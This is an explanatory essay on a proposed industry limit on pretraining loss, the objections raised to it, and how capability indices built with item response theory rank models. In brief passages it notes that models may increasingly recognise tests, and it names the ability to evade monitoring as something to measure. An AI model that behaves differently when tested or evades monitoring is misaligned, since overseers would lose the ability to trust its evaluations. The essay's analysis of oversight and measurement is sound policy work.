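Pachocki proposed that developers commit to "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". A limit on loss would be a floor, since lower loss is better, and developers would promise not to train a model below it. They could cross the first limit only after their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a concrete milestone. Pachocki's example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or programs check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Further limits could follow, each with its own milestone.

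The reason for stopping at a number is that nobody knows which abilities lie beyond it. Pachocki doesn't know which will appear between 0.68 and 0.70, and thinks developers may not be testing for them. Pachocki also expects models to recognise tests more often and current audits to become less reliable. A limit on loss could apply before anyone had identified the dangerous ability, whereas a task-based limit can't apply until someone has written a task that tests for it.

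Unlike a compute threshold, a limit on loss also accounts for better algorithms. It could cover the 2026 Claude models that Anthropic trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, if their loss was low enough.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties that Pachocki acknowledged. Developers' figures are hard to compare, a loss figure doesn't correspond to any particular test of danger, and the measure leaves out progress after pretraining. The fourth is that loss has an unknown floor. Some text, such as a randomly generated password, is unpredictable for any reader, so the loss can't reach zero. Nobody knows how close current models are to the floor, or how much ability the remaining improvement would bring.

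The milestone is harder to define than the limit. In a comment on Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), Zach Stein-Perlman objects that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, or is likely to find out soon. Without an agreed test, the limit could last indefinitely, or each developer could decide for itself that the milestone had been met. Larsen and colleagues also note that Pachocki did not name an adjudicator.

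### What loss misses

Kaplan's first objection is that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. Two products can share almost the same pretrained model but differ greatly in what they learned in later training. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's reply, gives the figures below. The last column shows scores from Epoch AI's capability index, and the other scores come from Anthropic's version of that index.

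| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128–130 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly equal to the next two | 130 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly equal | 133 | 134.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly equal | 140 | 141.6 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but is much less capable. A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scores about ten points higher. Epoch AI also ranks o3 higher, and its uncertainty intervals (131–139 for GPT-4.5 and 144–149 for o3) don't overlap, so the result isn't specific to Anthropic's index.

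Kaplan's examples come from 2024 and 2025, when developers were greatly expanding reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, so nearly all of the company's progress in that period came after pretraining. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports something similar in Anthropic's curve, where an unreleased model from November has a much lower loss and a much higher index score than Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. Loss would have been a poor limit in 2025 and might be a better one now, but a rule can't depend on developers continuing to make progress in the same way.

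### How a developer could stay above the limit

The second objection is that choices about training and evaluation can change the number. Larsen and colleagues give a deliberately silly example: a model that never outputs the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives some real tokens a probability of zero, and −ln(0) is infinite.

A less obvious version would be enough to avoid a limit. If a model gives one token in every thousand a probability of one in a billion, each of these tokens has a loss of about 20.7, and the average loss rises by about 0.02. That increase equals roughly a year of OpenAI's progress at the 2022–2025 rate, yet users might never notice it. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and give the model some extra training to bring out abilities the company has hidden. They also point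 out that some changes would be hard to classify. For example, a company might have good technical reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once, which also affects its measured loss.

Training a model on leaked test text is a familiar way to game a benchmark, but it doesn't help a developer avoid a limit based on loss. Memorising the text lowers the model's loss, which brings the developer closer to the limit.

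Companies also split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict a document equally well, with a total loss of 1,200, but one splits it into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700. Their losses per token are 0.92 and 0.71, so a limit of 0.80 would apply only to the second. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would solve this, and OpenAI staff told Davidmanheim that such an adjustment would be easy.

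Companies would still need to measure loss on a shared text. Each company currently uses its own data, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable, not their heights (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could create a common dataset fairly easily.

### Riskier methods and stored-up progress

Kaplan's third objection is that companies barred by a limit from improving pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which The Rupture Brief quotes Kaplan as calling possibly "a more dangerous path". Reinforcement learning can strengthen behaviour that scores well without doing what the developers intended, so a model that gets more of its ability this way may be harder to trust. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that existing pretrained models are good enough for reinforcement learning alone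 to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build better models despite the limit.

As Lorica reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), Anthropic also points out that companies could use the time to find better training methods. Larsen and colleagues call the result an overhang, progress a company has discovered but not used. If another company stole the methods, or the limit was lifted, models could improve very quickly. A limit on training compute has a similar problem, since the unused chips remain available.

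They still support the proposal, because a delay is useful even if some of the lost progress comes back later, and companies could add rules on reinforcement learning once they had agreed on a first limit. They would prefer a version that also restricts research on pretraining algorithms.

Kaplan and Pachocki disagree less than their exchange suggests. Pachocki proposed perplexity "and other measurements" and acknowledged the gap after pretraining. Kaplan still calls loss "an excellent research tool", but he wants to measure overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He also wants to share data with OpenAI. According to The Rupture Brief, Kaplan's article also raises the possibility of placing outside evaluators inside the companies, which neither Pachocki's essay nor a later one by OpenAI's leaders mentions. This difference may matter more,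 because without outside evaluators each company would calculate its own score on text that nobody else can see.

### How a capability index works

A capability index takes reinforcement learning into account because it measures the finished model. The best-known one, the Epoch Capabilities Index, uses item response theory, which psychologists developed for human examinations. For each model and benchmark, it assumes that:

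P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the slope, which determines how sharply the benchmark separates models whose ability is close to D. When C equals D, the model scores 50%. The researchers know only the scores, so they use a computer to find the values of C, D and a that best fit all the scores.

In the example below, both benchmarks have a slope of 1. The old one has a difficulty of 0 and the new one a difficulty of 4.

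| Model | Ability | Old benchmark | New benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | −1 | 27% | 0.7% |
| Middle | 2 | 88% | 12% |
| Late | 5 | 99.3% | 73% |

The middle model connects the two benchmarks. Its 88% on the old benchmark places it 2 units above that benchmark's difficulty, and its 12% on the new one places it 2 units below, so the new benchmark is 4 units harder. The late model's 73% on the new benchmark then puts its ability at 4 + 1 = 5. This calculation doesn't require the late model's score on the old benchmark, which is saturated. A model with an ability of 6 would score 99.8% there, only half a percentage point more than the late model, and a few errors in the official answers could easily hide that difference.

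The index can therefore outlast all of its original benchmarks, provided that some models are tested on both the old benchmarks and the new ones. But errors in linking the benchmarks carry forward. If some of the new questions had leaked and the middle model had scored 18% instead of 12%, the new benchmark would appear to be only 3.5 units harder. The late model's ability would then be estimated at 4.5, and every later model measured through that benchmark would also be half a unit too low. Using many models and benchmarks reduces the effect of any one error. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) puts Epoch AI's data at about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, with most models tested on only a minority of the benchmarks.

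The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI rescaled the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on this scale.

An index also becomes less certain when new benchmarks don't keep up with improving models. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, most of the benchmarks were too easy for that model, which widened the uncertainty in its score. Anthropic divided the index's recent rate of growth by its earlier rate. The result was 1.86 if the recent period began with Opus 4.5 and 4.28 if it began with Opus 4.6. Both ratios indicate that progress had sped up, but a rule that took effect at a threefold increase would have applied only under the second.

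### Where people come back in

Epoch AI can calculate a model's score on its capability index without testing any people. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) explains that the index compares models with other language models. But people choose the benchmarks, and they mostly choose work that people do and care about. An index built from mathematics and programming tests would give a model no credit for learning to predict protein structures.

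The choice of benchmarks matters even among ordinary subjects. GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index, but Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164 on an index of software benchmarks only. Adding more programming tests to the general index could reverse the order without any change in either model. Loss has a similar bias because it depends on what the test text contains. OpenAI's loss figure measures how well a model predicts OpenAI's code, and a model could become much better at chemistry without improving that figure much.

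People also have to decide which number is dangerous. Epoch AI warns that absolute scores on its index are meaningless by themselves. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who said of OpenAI's curve that nobody on Earth had predicted "which capabilities would fall where on this y-axis". A regulator who wants a limit on help with weapons would first have to find out what a model at a given score lets a novice do, for example by running a laboratory trial with human participants. Any uncertainty in the trial's results would carry over to the limit. The limit also might not fit the next model with the same score, which could be better at biology and worse at mathematics.

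### Whether every point is the same size

Epoch AI presents its scale as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has equal intervals. In everyday use, a degree Celsius is the same amount of heating at any temperature, but nothing comparable shows that two ten-point gains in capability are equally large.

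The intervals in an index come from the S-shaped curve that converts scores into ability, which researchers use mainly by convention. The curve in the formula above treats a rise in score from 99% to 99.9% as 1.16 times as large as a rise from 50% to 88%. A curve based on the normal distribution, which has a very similar shape, treats it as 0.65 times as large. Both curves may fit the benchmark data equally well.

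Lewis considers this a relatively minor problem, because changing the curve affects the gaps between particular models more than the overall trend. A more serious problem is that researchers design new benchmarks around what current models can nearly do. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Reasoning models appeared at about that time, but so did many new benchmarks for mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning. If the new benchmarks emphasised what the new models were good at, they could account for part of the acceleration. Lewis accepts that the evidence for this is far from conclusive.

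Researchers could avoid some of these problems by using only benchmarks with the same slope. A gain of one unit would then multiply a model's odds of success by the same factor on every benchmark. Lewis replies that the resulting scale would measure how well models answer benchmark questions, and that real ability could still rise with it along a curve of almost any shape.

Other measures have the same problem. A fall in training loss from 0.99 to 0.91 is larger than one from 0.76 to 0.70, but Pachocki expects the smaller fall to bring transformative abilities. When Epoch AI launched its capabilities index, it found that a gain of five points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon. A rise from 130 to 150 on the index would therefore correspond to about a sixteenfold increase in time horizon. Lewis uses time horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6.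 Taken literally, these figures would make that single update a greater advance than all previous progress in AI.

These arguments do little to weaken the case for a fixed limit, which needs only a reliable ranking of models. If a model that scores 170 is almost always more capable than one that scores 160, a rule can require safeguards at 170 without anyone knowing how much more capable it is. Lewis agrees that benchmark results can usually support claims about ranking. The GPT-4.5 and o3 figures show that loss does not rank models reliably when developers use different amounts of reinforcement learning, while both versions of the index rank these two models correctly.

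Rules about speed are more vulnerable because they require equal intervals on the index. Anthropic's research threshold depends on whether the speed of progress has doubled, which METR estimated using Anthropic's index. A partial remedy is to repeat the calculation with other curves and other sets of benchmarks, and to trust a doubling only if it appears in most of them. Keeping the same benchmarks would remove the effect of changing the tests, but this is possible only over short periods. In the example above, the early model scores 0.7% on the new benchmark and the late model scores 99.3% on the old one, so neither test can measure both models.
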